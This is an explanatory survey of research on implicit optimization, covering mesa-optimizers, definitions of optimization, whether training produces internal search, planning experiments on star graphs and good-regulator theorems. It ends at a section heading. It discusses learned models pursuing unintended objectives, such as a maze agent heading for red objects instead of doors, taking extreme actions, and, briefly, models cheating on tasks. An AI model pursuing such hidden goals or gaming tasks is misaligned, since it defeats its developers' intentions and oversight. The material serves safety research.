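# Detecting implicit optimization in systems that were not built to pursue goals

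## What is implicit optimization?

In computing, optimization is the search for an option that makes some measure as large or as small as possible, such as the shortest delivery route or the neural network settings that give the fewest errors. Usually an engineer builds in this search deliberately. Implicit optimization is reliable pressure towards some set of outcomes in a system whose designers gave it no goal to pursue at run time. For example, developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but nobody gives it a goal to pursue in conversation. It might have acquired one anyway, and there is no agreed way to find out.

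The question of whether a system implicitly optimizes arises for three kinds of system. Imitation-trained models reproduce recorded behaviour, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a chess expert. Simple search procedures compare options against a test, often one so narrow that their programmers would hardly call it a goal. Fixed-rule components, such as thermostats, respond to the same reading in the same way every time. Each system has a policy, a possibly random rule that maps situations to actions. It is difficult to say when a policy amounts to optimization, and researchers have given several incompatible answers.

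### Three programs in a maze

A marker starts at (0,0) in a three-by-three maze and must reach the exit at (2,2), with squares numbered by column and then row from the bottom left. Three programs can move it. The first stores a list of moves: right, right, up, up. The second goes right at every square if the way is open, and otherwise goes up. The third runs breadth-first search, a standard route-finding method. Using a map of the maze, it extends all possible routes from the start one step at a time, checks whether each newly reached square is the exit, and returns the first route that gets there. If the search always tries right before up and the maze has no walls between squares, all three programs move the marker along the same four steps.

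Now block one step with a wall, and suppose that a move into a wall leaves the marker where it is.

| Program | Open maze | (1,0) to (2,0) blocked | (2,1) to (2,2) blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | Exit: right, right, up, up | Ends at (1,2) | Ends at (2,1) |
| Right if open, otherwise up | Exit: right, right, up, up | Exit: right, up, right, up | Stuck at (2,1) |
| Breadth-first search | Exit: right, right, up, up | Exit: right, up, right, up | Exit: right, up, up, right |

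Blocking the step from (1,0) to (2,0) makes only the list fail. The rule and the search still make the same moves, so an observer who had seen only these two mazes would have no grounds for calling one a planner and the other a reflex. Blocking the step from (2,1) to (2,2) instead makes the rule fail too, because it leads the marker into a corner and has no instruction for leaving it. The search program avoids the corner because it compares that dead end with the route through (1,2) before the marker moves.

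### Optimization as something inside the system

Much of the safety literature starts from a definition based on internal structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Internal search here means a computation that generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses one. Only the breadth-first program qualifies. Its candidates are routes, its objective is a test for the exit square, and it picks the route that passes.

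A trained system may involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, which searches through possible network weights. If the resulting model also searches internally according to an objective it represents, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, using a prefix they give as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and does not imply that there is a small agent inside it. Good training performance does not make a model a mesa-optimizer. An image classifier, for example, is heavily optimized for accuracy but generally does no optimization itself.

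The example that motivated looking inside the system is a bottle cap. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan) considers definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acting randomly. A cap on a bottle of water easily meets such definitions, since without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimizing. The stored list in the maze example is similar. It gets the marker to the exit far more reliably than random moves would, but the person who wrote it did all the searching.

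Filan did not find the cap a wholly convincing counterexample, because one could exclude it by arguing that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "optimizer". The liver cannot be excluded this way, because it is complex and hard to describe. Without his liver, Filan's bank balance would fall sharply, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the balance. So having a useful effect is not sufficient for being an optimizer. In a later note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that it is not necessary either. If a search program has an identical backup standing by, removing the first program would not change the outcome, even though that program was searching.

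Evan Hubinger gave another reason for the structural definition in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Training favours some internal structures over others, such as simple ones, so estimating how likely it is to produce an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Applying the definition, however, requires someone to interpret the internals correctly. Filan gave the example of a badly written program that finds the shortest path through a maze, in which a variable named "my_utility" holds the path length and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes it. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that an investigator who could see only the labels would get it backwards.

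### Optimization as a tendency of the whole

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behavior. It is a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even when disturbed on the way. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess *x* to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 mid-run, the next step begins to correct it. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer if a variable were changed like this. Another example is a team of builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint, who would rebuild a wall in the morning if someone removed it overnight.

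Systems can be optimizing systems to different degrees. A ball in a valley is a weak one, because gravity will bring the ball back after a push but not over a barrier. Adding a robot that works to keep the ball at the bottom lets the system withstand far more. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle with a cap isn't one either, because its target set, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the set it starts from, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint declined to say whether the liver is an optimizer. It is a necessary part of an optimizing system, a working person in an economy, but asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

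In the maze, the structural and behavioural definitions each include a system that the other excludes. If someone moves the marker mid-route to another of the open maze's nine squares, the fixed rule still brings it to (2,2). The rule and the maze together are therefore an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although nothing in the system searches. A breadth-first program that plans once and then plays back its route is an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but it can leave the marker stranded after the same disturbance. It satisfies both definitions only if it plans again after each move. The search program does better on retargetability, another property Flint described. Changing its stored exit to (0,2) makes it take the marker there, whereas the fixed rule would need rewriting.

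Neither definition is easy to turn into a test for a neural network. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) pointed out that an image classifier narrows an enormous range of pictures, layer by layer, to a single label. That resembles convergence on a small target, yet few people would call it the worrying kind of optimization. They were also dissatisfied with "search". A person choosing a chess move may first look for threats that any good move has to meet, and a network that worked this way might never contain a complete candidate move for an investigator to find.

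### Goals as a way of predicting

Philosophers had met a version of this problem earlier, when they asked whether machines have beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the currents through its circuits (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or suppose that it has certain information and goals and work out what it would be most rational to do (the intentional stance). Only the intentional stance was practical for predicting the best chess programs of the day.

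A system is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if supposing that it is trying to bring about a given outcome predicts its behaviour well, and better than a plainer description does. Without the second condition, the stance would fit everything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a lectern in a lecture room, which one could credit with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilized world. The supposed desire correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett argues that it adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do. Later researchers have turned the idea into numerical scores, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a supposed goal's predictions with those of random choice.

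Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's attempt to predict it. This could suggest that goals are a matter of taste, but in the later essay he argues that although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Martians who could compute the path of every atom in a stockbroker's body would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this argument to AI and treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as at least good evidence that it is an agent.

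Critics doubt that the stance transfers so well. Filan objected that a definition based on it no longer works once one has the source code and can compute the behaviour mechanically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more practical problem. We can infer what a dog believes from its actions because we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety. With language models, nobody is sure which drives to assume, if any, so an observer has to guess the goals and the beliefs together. The stance does have one advantage over examining a system's internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) notes that two systems may both head for cheese by radically different internal means, which doesn't affect an observer of behaviour but is a serious problem for a detector that reads only internal states.

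### Selection, control and stored answers

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "optimization" for two activities, which Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates. A selection process, such as a program that tries out one set of network weights after another, can construct any candidate, get a score for it and try again, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt in which every correction matters. A selection process is fairly easy to evaluate by comparing its choice with a random one. Evaluating a controller requires imagining attempts that never happened, and often also guessing the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the system is supposed to favour.

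Demski ordered several objects by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and almost no moving parts. A thermostat corrects deviations from a set temperature. A plant is like a very complex thermostat whose target isn't written down anywhere. A guided missile may use a simple world model, meaning internal information that lets it predict how its actions affect its surroundings, but still steer by formula. A chess program is a controller because it must play each game well, but it chooses every move by searching. Only the chess program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thought this definition was too narrow, because a powerful controller might push the world hard in a bad direction without searching. The objection seems right for implicit optimization, which is broader than mesa-optimization. However, Demski described search and control as two loose clusters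 and was still somewhat confused about the distinction.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* also distinguishes kinds of optimization by when the computation happens. Direct optimization computes a fresh answer for each situation, as a chess engine does when it explores a tree of moves. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to answers using solved cases. Building the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. The maze has twelve places where a wall could stand between neighbouring squares, so it has 2¹², or 4,096, possible layouts. One could run breadth-first search once on each layout and store the results in a table. The table would be an amortized policy, which recalls or approximates good answers learned earlier, and it would match the search program in every layout without searching.

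Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. The Go program AlphaGo used learned guesses about good moves to guide a direct search. In Millidge's terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortized system will sometimes create a direct optimizer inside it, because solving each problem afresh is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge thought powerful internal search was difficult in current networks because a single pass has a fixed number of steps, but saw another route to it in language models, where each pass produces a word that becomes input to later passes.

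### Why hidden optimization would matter for safety

The table and the search program behave alike until they are given a case that nobody prepared for. According to Millidge, an amortized system is likely to behave in new situations much as it did before, while a direct optimizer with enough computing time can depart from its past behaviour without limit. A developer who mistook a direct optimizer for an amortized system would overestimate its safety.

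Hubinger and colleagues describe two dangers. A model might optimize when its programmers never intended it to, and take extreme actions outside its intended scope. It might also optimize for the wrong thing. For example, a developer might reward a maze-running agent for reaching doors, when every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door, which is worse than getting lost if reaching the object does harm.

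This argument applies even when no one set out to build an agent. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, states that mesa-optimizers can arise whenever gradient descent, the standard training method, shapes a flexible model, including one trained to predict the next word. It gives no estimate of how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions under which training would produce them were very poorly understood. They also left open whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent objective, and whether internal search is enough for it to do so.

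## Does training for good performance produce internal optimizers?

Training adjusts a model based on its outputs, regardless of the computation that produced them. It will produce internal search only if searching is the best way to get the outputs right, or the easiest way for training to find. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives two main reasons to expect this: search generalizes to new situations, and it compresses many specific answers into a short program. These arguments concern what training tends to find and don't prove that competent behaviour requires a particular structure.

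### Why search might pay

Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. The three-by-three maze doesn't need it either, since a table can hold a route for each of its 4,096 layouts. But a ten-by-ten maze has 180 places where a wall could stand, so it has about 10⁵⁴ layouts, far too many for any table to hold. Training would cover almost none of them, but breadth-first search can solve any of them without preparation.

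Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a toy model. They measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can apply *P* bits in total to a model that will face *N* situations, each of which needs its own policy. If training spends everything on tuning the model's responses, it has to divide the bits among all *N* situations. Alternatively, it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that supplies *x* bits in whichever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

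(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits, and the toy model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 600 of them, leaving 400 for tuning. With ten situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while building the search procedure gives each one 40 + 20 = 60. With a hundred situations, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, while search gives each one 4 + 20 = 24. In this example, search gives each situation more bits than tuning alone once there are more than 30 situations.

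The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two situations share a good policy. A system can solve many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing routes. If one such rule works for thousands of layouts, training doesn't have to divide its effort among as many policies, and search loses much of its advantage. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

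The compression argument is based on the tendency of training to favour simple solutions. Penalties on large weights and the limited size of the network both contribute to this tendency. A general route-finding program is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so if the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze could produce a program that solves all mazes. The argument applies only to tasks with some structure, since a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression.

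Hubinger and colleagues also suggested how models trained to imitate people might develop internal optimizers. People often plan, so predicting what they will do or write may require some ability to reason about plans. A model might then use that ability to make plans of its own. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it experimentally.

### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the compression argument. Programmers value short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but the shortest program may be absurdly slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. A neural network's size, by contrast, fixes the amount of computation in advance. Vendrov's illustrative budget was 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100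 kilobytes of working memory. Any search would use part of that budget, leaving less for a better collection of rules. A shorter program has no offsetting advantage unless gradient descent strongly favours short programs, which Vendrov doubted.

Commenters disputed that last point. One argued that simple behaviours correspond to more settings of the weights, so training from a random start is more likely to land on them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. For instance, if a model is just one large grid of numbers, its behaviour generally can't be described more briefly than by the grid itself. They disagreed about which kind of simplicity training favours, an empirical question that neither side settled.

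Vendrov excluded controllers such as thermostats from the claim and said that training might still produce search in randomized mazes, where few shortcuts exist.

John Wentworth objected that Vendrov had attacked only a crude form of search. Wentworth understood search as any procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, and noted that people do this mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov answered that someone who weighs a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching, and that Wentworth's description would include methods that calculate the best answer without trying any candidates. Vendrov's usage is closer to what this section means by internal search. But the argument that search takes too much computation is strongest against procedures that evaluate thousands of candidates, and much weaker against a network that uses learned rules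 to pick three good options and then compares them.

Even if search would perform best, training may never produce it. Gradient descent makes small changes that each improve performance, so it can build a search procedure only if the partial versions are already useful. Hubinger and colleagues called this the problem of reachability.

### How much planning fits in one pass?

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured the longest chain of elementary operations a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,662 operations. Each layer uses many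 operations, so this does not mean the model can take thousands of planning steps. They also noted that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve some general planning problems.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, finds that a measure similar to this limit closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. A change of design could raise it much faster. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a block of text over repeated rounds. Its maximum depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, but only 1.1 times if people can interpret what passes between the rounds.

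*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs to test how much planning a model learns to do in one forward pass. In a star graph, several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives a scrambled list of connections and must name the first node on the arm that ends at a given target. All the arms look alike from the centre, so the model can only beat chance by tracing connections before it answers.

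A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps of lookahead, and adding layers did not get it to four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 reached seven with its written reasoning switched off, after seeing some worked examples. The standard was generous, because a model passed at a given depth if it reliably beat chance for at least one number of arms.

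The limit seems to come more from what training finds than from what the networks can represent. Models trained on five-step problems could go on to solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps when their training mixed easy and hard problems. Both results fit the worry about reachability, which is that a deep procedure is hard to find all at once but easier to build up from a shallow one.

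The ceiling disappears when models can write out intermediate steps. After only 20 training updates, models that wrote out the trace from target to centre could solve 20-step graphs. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning rather than more reasoning within a single pass. So if a language model carries out a long search, much of that search probably happens in the text it writes.

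### One module or many fragments?

A mesa-optimizer need not contain a compact search module, and the transformer's design makes such a module unlikely. A breadth-first search program stores one copy of the operation that extends a route and runs it repeatedly. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once per forward pass, so the network would need a separate copy of the operation in every layer that used it. Training might put those weights to better use, such as encoding rules of thumb that skip most of the steps.

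However, networks can pack many computations into the same weights. If a general search procedure helped with enough different tasks, several copies of it might be worth the space. Networks that reuse the same layers would not need the copies. The star-graph results are some evidence that the computation is instead spread across layers, because in the small transformers that succeeded, different layers attended to different points along the path. But this was one simple task, and its steps were much the same each time.

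One could test whether a model has a general search module by comparing how it plays chess and Go. The same tree search can serve both games, so a model with such a module should use many of the same components for each, while a model that relies on separate rules of thumb should not. If the computation is scattered across the model, an investigator who looks for a single module could miss it.

### Are language models giant lookup tables?

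A 2026 forum post, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, takes the case against internal search further. It tries to explain why language models have become very capable without behaving like the relentless optimizers its author would have predicted in 2019. The post proposes that a model stores an enormous number of overlapping circuits in its weights, each a small piece of computation that does one job. In this account, a quick, highly parallel process selects a suitable circuit for the current text, and that circuit's output becomes part of the input for the next one.

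One piece of evidence against internal optimizers is that models stuck on a hard problem often try one strategy after another, and less often build a new strategy from the details of past failures. Their cheating on tasks also looks opportunistic, with no larger plan behind it. These are impressions from use, and a weak planner might behave the same way. If models do lack internal optimizers, though, developers could make a model safe by finding and suppressing its bad circuits one at a time. One very speculative guess is that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion of them.

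A controlled test gives the idea some support. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asks models to follow a link from one person to another and retrieve the second person's birth year. Most models trained on general text scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added to the question. Still, the result shows that ordinary text training can produce a first sign of two-step reasoning, even in models that are small by current standards.

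The main objections concern how circuits combine. The post treats the single token passed between steps as a severe bottleneck. But a commenter pointed out that a transformer also has access to its internal states at earlier positions. If an early layer computes a plan at one word, later layers can use it at the following words without the model ever writing it down. Another commenter noted that simple circuits can be chained into almost any program, just as logic gates can. The author conceded that long written reasoning complicates the argument, which is therefore much stronger for a single pass than for a model that writes thousands of words before it acts.

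A separate essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), claims that a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. This claim is only about behaviour and is easier to test. If it is right, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's, so a model should struggle more than a person when the rules of chess change slightly. A model that searched for moves using the new rules would have less trouble.

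### Does predicting the next token discourage planning?

The exact training signal matters, as well as the general pressure for good performance discussed so far. Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true preceding text rather than from its own earlier outputs. In principle this does not prevent planning, because a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce any text, including carefully planned text. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that training may fail to find such a predictor.

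Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star graph to show how teacher forcing can teach a model a shortcut. Their models had to write out the whole path from the centre to the target. Once the first node is in place, each later node is easy to predict because only one connection leads outwards from the node before it. During teacher forcing the model always sees the correct previous node, so it can learn to follow connections without ever considering the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

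With the cheat, only the first node gives the model a training signal for planning. To get that node right, the model has to trace every connection back from the target. A procedure with one wrong step does no better than a guess, so training doesn't reward partial solutions. If there are *c* possible operations at each of *l* steps, there are *c*ˡ combinations to try.

The experiments matched this account. Models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with *d* arms they found the right path only about one time in *d*. When the researchers placed a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not it led to the target. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the target, even models that had not been pretrained learned the task.

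Xu and colleagues later narrowed the result by showing that a small transformer could learn three steps through next-token training. They asked it only for the first node, which rules out the Clever Hans cheat, and it still reached a limit. This suggests that the deeper obstacle is the all-or-nothing training signal, and that the cheat does harm by removing the other sources of guidance.

Small changes to the training signal can make a large difference to performance. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on star graphs with two arms. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance, however much data they added. Training the model to predict one further token as well raised accuracy to 100%. They then tried a branching tree that requires a choice at every node, which prevents the shortcut from working.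 On this task, next-token training improved with more data, but training to predict several tokens still did better in most settings.

The gains vary by task. On 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10% to 87% by predicting seven tokens at once. On Countdown, which involves combining numbers to reach a total, the same change raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also reports modest gains on a block-stacking task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network trained to predict its own next internal state, which solved close to 100% of star graphs of every shape tested. Some leading models, such as DeepSeek-V3, already use multi-token prediction, so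 we can't assume that every language model has had the weaker signal.

A model can solve a star graph without internal search. Xu et al. and Huang et al. both found attention patterns that suggest the successful models work backwards from the target. Each node on an arm has only one incoming connection, so this method can look ahead through a chain of lookups, without generating or comparing alternatives. The 3-SAT result is a better candidate for search, but accuracy alone does not show how the model found its answers.

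### Does reinforcement learning encourage it?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can depend on the final result, so a model that copies locally plausible steps but reaches the wrong result gets no reward. This seems to push models towards outcomes more directly than imitation does.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied how models learn to find paths through a network of nodes. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption, the best a model can do by imitation is to pick each next node as often as the training paths did, given the target and the current node. If that target and current node never appeared together in training, the model's output could be anything.

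A basic form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, is provably equivalent to imitation training on the correct paths that the model itself has just produced. It helps through exploration, because as the model improves, it finds correct paths that were missing from the original data, and these become new training material. However, the model's answers become less and less varied, even after it has reached perfect accuracy on the training problems.

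This is evidence for stronger pressure towards outcomes, but not for internal search. The simplifying assumption is that the model's choice depends only on the target and the current node, and experiments with a one-layer transformer supported it. Such a model is still an amortized policy, in effect a table that lists a choice for each pair of target and current node. Reinforcement learning has filled in more of this table and corrected some entries.

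Search may instead develop in the model's written reasoning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers a model whose training data mix short answers with long ones that show their working. The first round of training the model on its own rewarded answers is equivalent to next-token training on a mix with different proportions of short and long answers. If the long answers are correct more often, reward will make them more common, along with any trying and checking they contain.

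The success of reinforcement learning also depends on how often a model already produces the behavior being rewarded. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that had a 3.5% chance of producing the target output before training eventually learned to produce it, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 0.3% largely failed. Rewarding good outcomes may therefore amplify a search procedure that a model already has some tendency to use, but it is less likely to create one from nothing.

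### Which premises can experiments test?

The dispute over what counts as search is partly about words, but researchers can test most of the other premises on small networks, where they control the task and the training.

| Premise | Possible test | Result that would favour internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks outrun rules of thumb | Train networks on more and more kinds of maze, then test them on new kinds | Accuracy holds up where known rules of thumb fail |
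| Training favours short programs | Keep the task fixed and vary the network's size and the penalties on its weights | Stronger pressure for simplicity makes candidate comparison more common |
| Search is worth its run-time cost | Vary the number of layers, or let the network reuse them | Extra steps go into comparing more candidates |
| Training can reach a search procedure | Compare training on hard problems alone with a mixture of easy and hard ones | Search appears in both cases, or the mixture leads to it reliably |
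| Rewarding outcomes strengthens search | Train matched networks by imitation and by reward on the same problems | Only the rewarded networks compare candidates, or they do so more |

In each of these tests, researchers would have to examine the networks' internals as well as their scores, because a better set of stored rules can also raise scores. For example, they could train a network to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. A standard algorithm solves this problem by building a table of the best total value for each smaller weight limit. If those intermediate values appeared inside the network, and changing one of them changed the network's answer as it would change the algorithm's, that would be good evidence that training had found an optimization procedure.

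## What does competent behaviour prove about internal structure?

Arguments from training can make internal search seem more or less likely, but they always leave room for exceptions. A proof that some behaviour is impossible without certain internals would be more useful, because an investigator could then establish that a system has those internals by testing for the behaviour. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal. He warned that the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms so that the implication was true, useful and faithful to the original idea.

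### The lookup table

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table. It works like the table of 4,096 maze layouts, but lists a planner's action for every possible history of observations, so it behaves exactly like the planner without planning. Such a table is logically possible, though it would usually be far too big to build.

Garrabrant replied that the table had to come from somewhere. Perhaps the only way to get one that behaves like an agent is for an agent-like system to work out the entries. He conjectured more broadly that agent-like behaviour always comes with agent-like architecture, whether in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out the good one. A commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds the same way whenever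 it meets the same stimulus. Evolution did the searching for the wasp, and Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution.

This reply may save the conjecture, but it makes the conjecture much less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a network searches when it runs. Every trained network has an optimizer in its history, the training algorithm, and a model trained by imitation also has the people whose behaviour it copies. The conjecture could therefore hold for a network that does no planning.

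John Wentworth's version, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), starts with a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. Wentworth hoped to show that the system itself very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system's size or optimizing power grows. He required the two to be separate parts. The search process exchanges only problems and plans with the rest of the system, while the world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof.

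Wentworth gave no credit for showing that a system behaves as if it had these parts. A commenter questioned whether the parts have to be separate even in a system that does model and plan. They described a program that starts with a rough plan, then repeatedly samples some candidate world models, checks how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan to suit the better ones. It should end up with the same plan as a program that models first and plans afterwards, but its memory never holds an overall picture of the world. The commenter thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning, but nobody in the discussion did so.

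### Regulators as models

The oldest relevant result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's state, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. A successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as it can be must be isomorphic with the system, matching it part for part.

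To prove the theorem, suppose the regulator sometimes answers the same state with different responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common, so the best regulator gets only one outcome from each state. If two responses give the same outcome, the simplest such regulator always uses the same one. The response is therefore a fixed function of the state, and Conant and Ashby called this function a model.

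That is a very weak sense of "model". *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that the function can be trivial. If pressing one button gives the same good outcome in every state, the best regulator always presses it and need not distinguish between states. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim.

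*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version with a more cautious conclusion. It assigns each internal state of a regulator the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that internal state. If the regulator keeps things within acceptable limits, these beliefs are consistent with its success and update much as a rational observer's would. But the theorem proves only that we can interpret the regulator this way, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance and which Wentworth would not count as a proof about internal structure.

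The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham formalized for linear control systems in 1976, comes closer to describing a mechanism. It applies to a controller that receives only an error signal, such as the gap between a car's speed and the speed the driver has set. On a steady slope, the car needs extra throttle even when the gap is zero. The controller is then receiving no information, so it must store the extra amount. On regularly rolling hills, it would have to generate a matching rise and fall internally. In general, a controller that holds the error at zero against a changing disturbance must contain something that changes in the same way.

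The principle's main premise is that the controller runs without outside information while it is succeeding, which is not true of a system that keeps watching the road. The conclusion is also only that the controller's states match those of the outside system, not that they would respond if that system were changed. Two accurate clocks in different towns match state for state, but moving the hands of one does not affect the other. Finally, the principle covers only the conditions in which the controller has already succeeded, whereas a planner also needs information about the bad states it is trying to leave.

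### Causal models from robust decisions

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, replaced perfect regulation with robustness. In their setting, an agent makes a decision that does not affect the things it is judged on, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent is told how the environment has been changed and must keep its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable expected score) low. It must do this for every local change, which fixes or transforms a single variable without reference to the others, and for every random mixture of such changes.

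Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. A causal model records which variables affect which, and how strongly, so one can work out the effects of changing any of them. The approximation error falls to zero as regret does. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

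The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that treating a patient is better after change A and not treating is better after change B. An experimenter tells the agent that A will happen with probability *q* and B otherwise, and raises *q* until the best decision switches from not treating to treating. If it switches at *q* = 1/4, the two options are equally good there, so a quarter of treatment's advantage under A equals three quarters of its disadvantage under B. The advantage is therefore three times the disadvantage. Enough of these comparisons determine all the numbers in the causal model, including those for variables that the agent never observes.

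This conclusion is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, but it assumes that the agent is robust to every change to every variable, which no one could test in a realistic environment. Richens and Everitt expected that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though they did not prove how much.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

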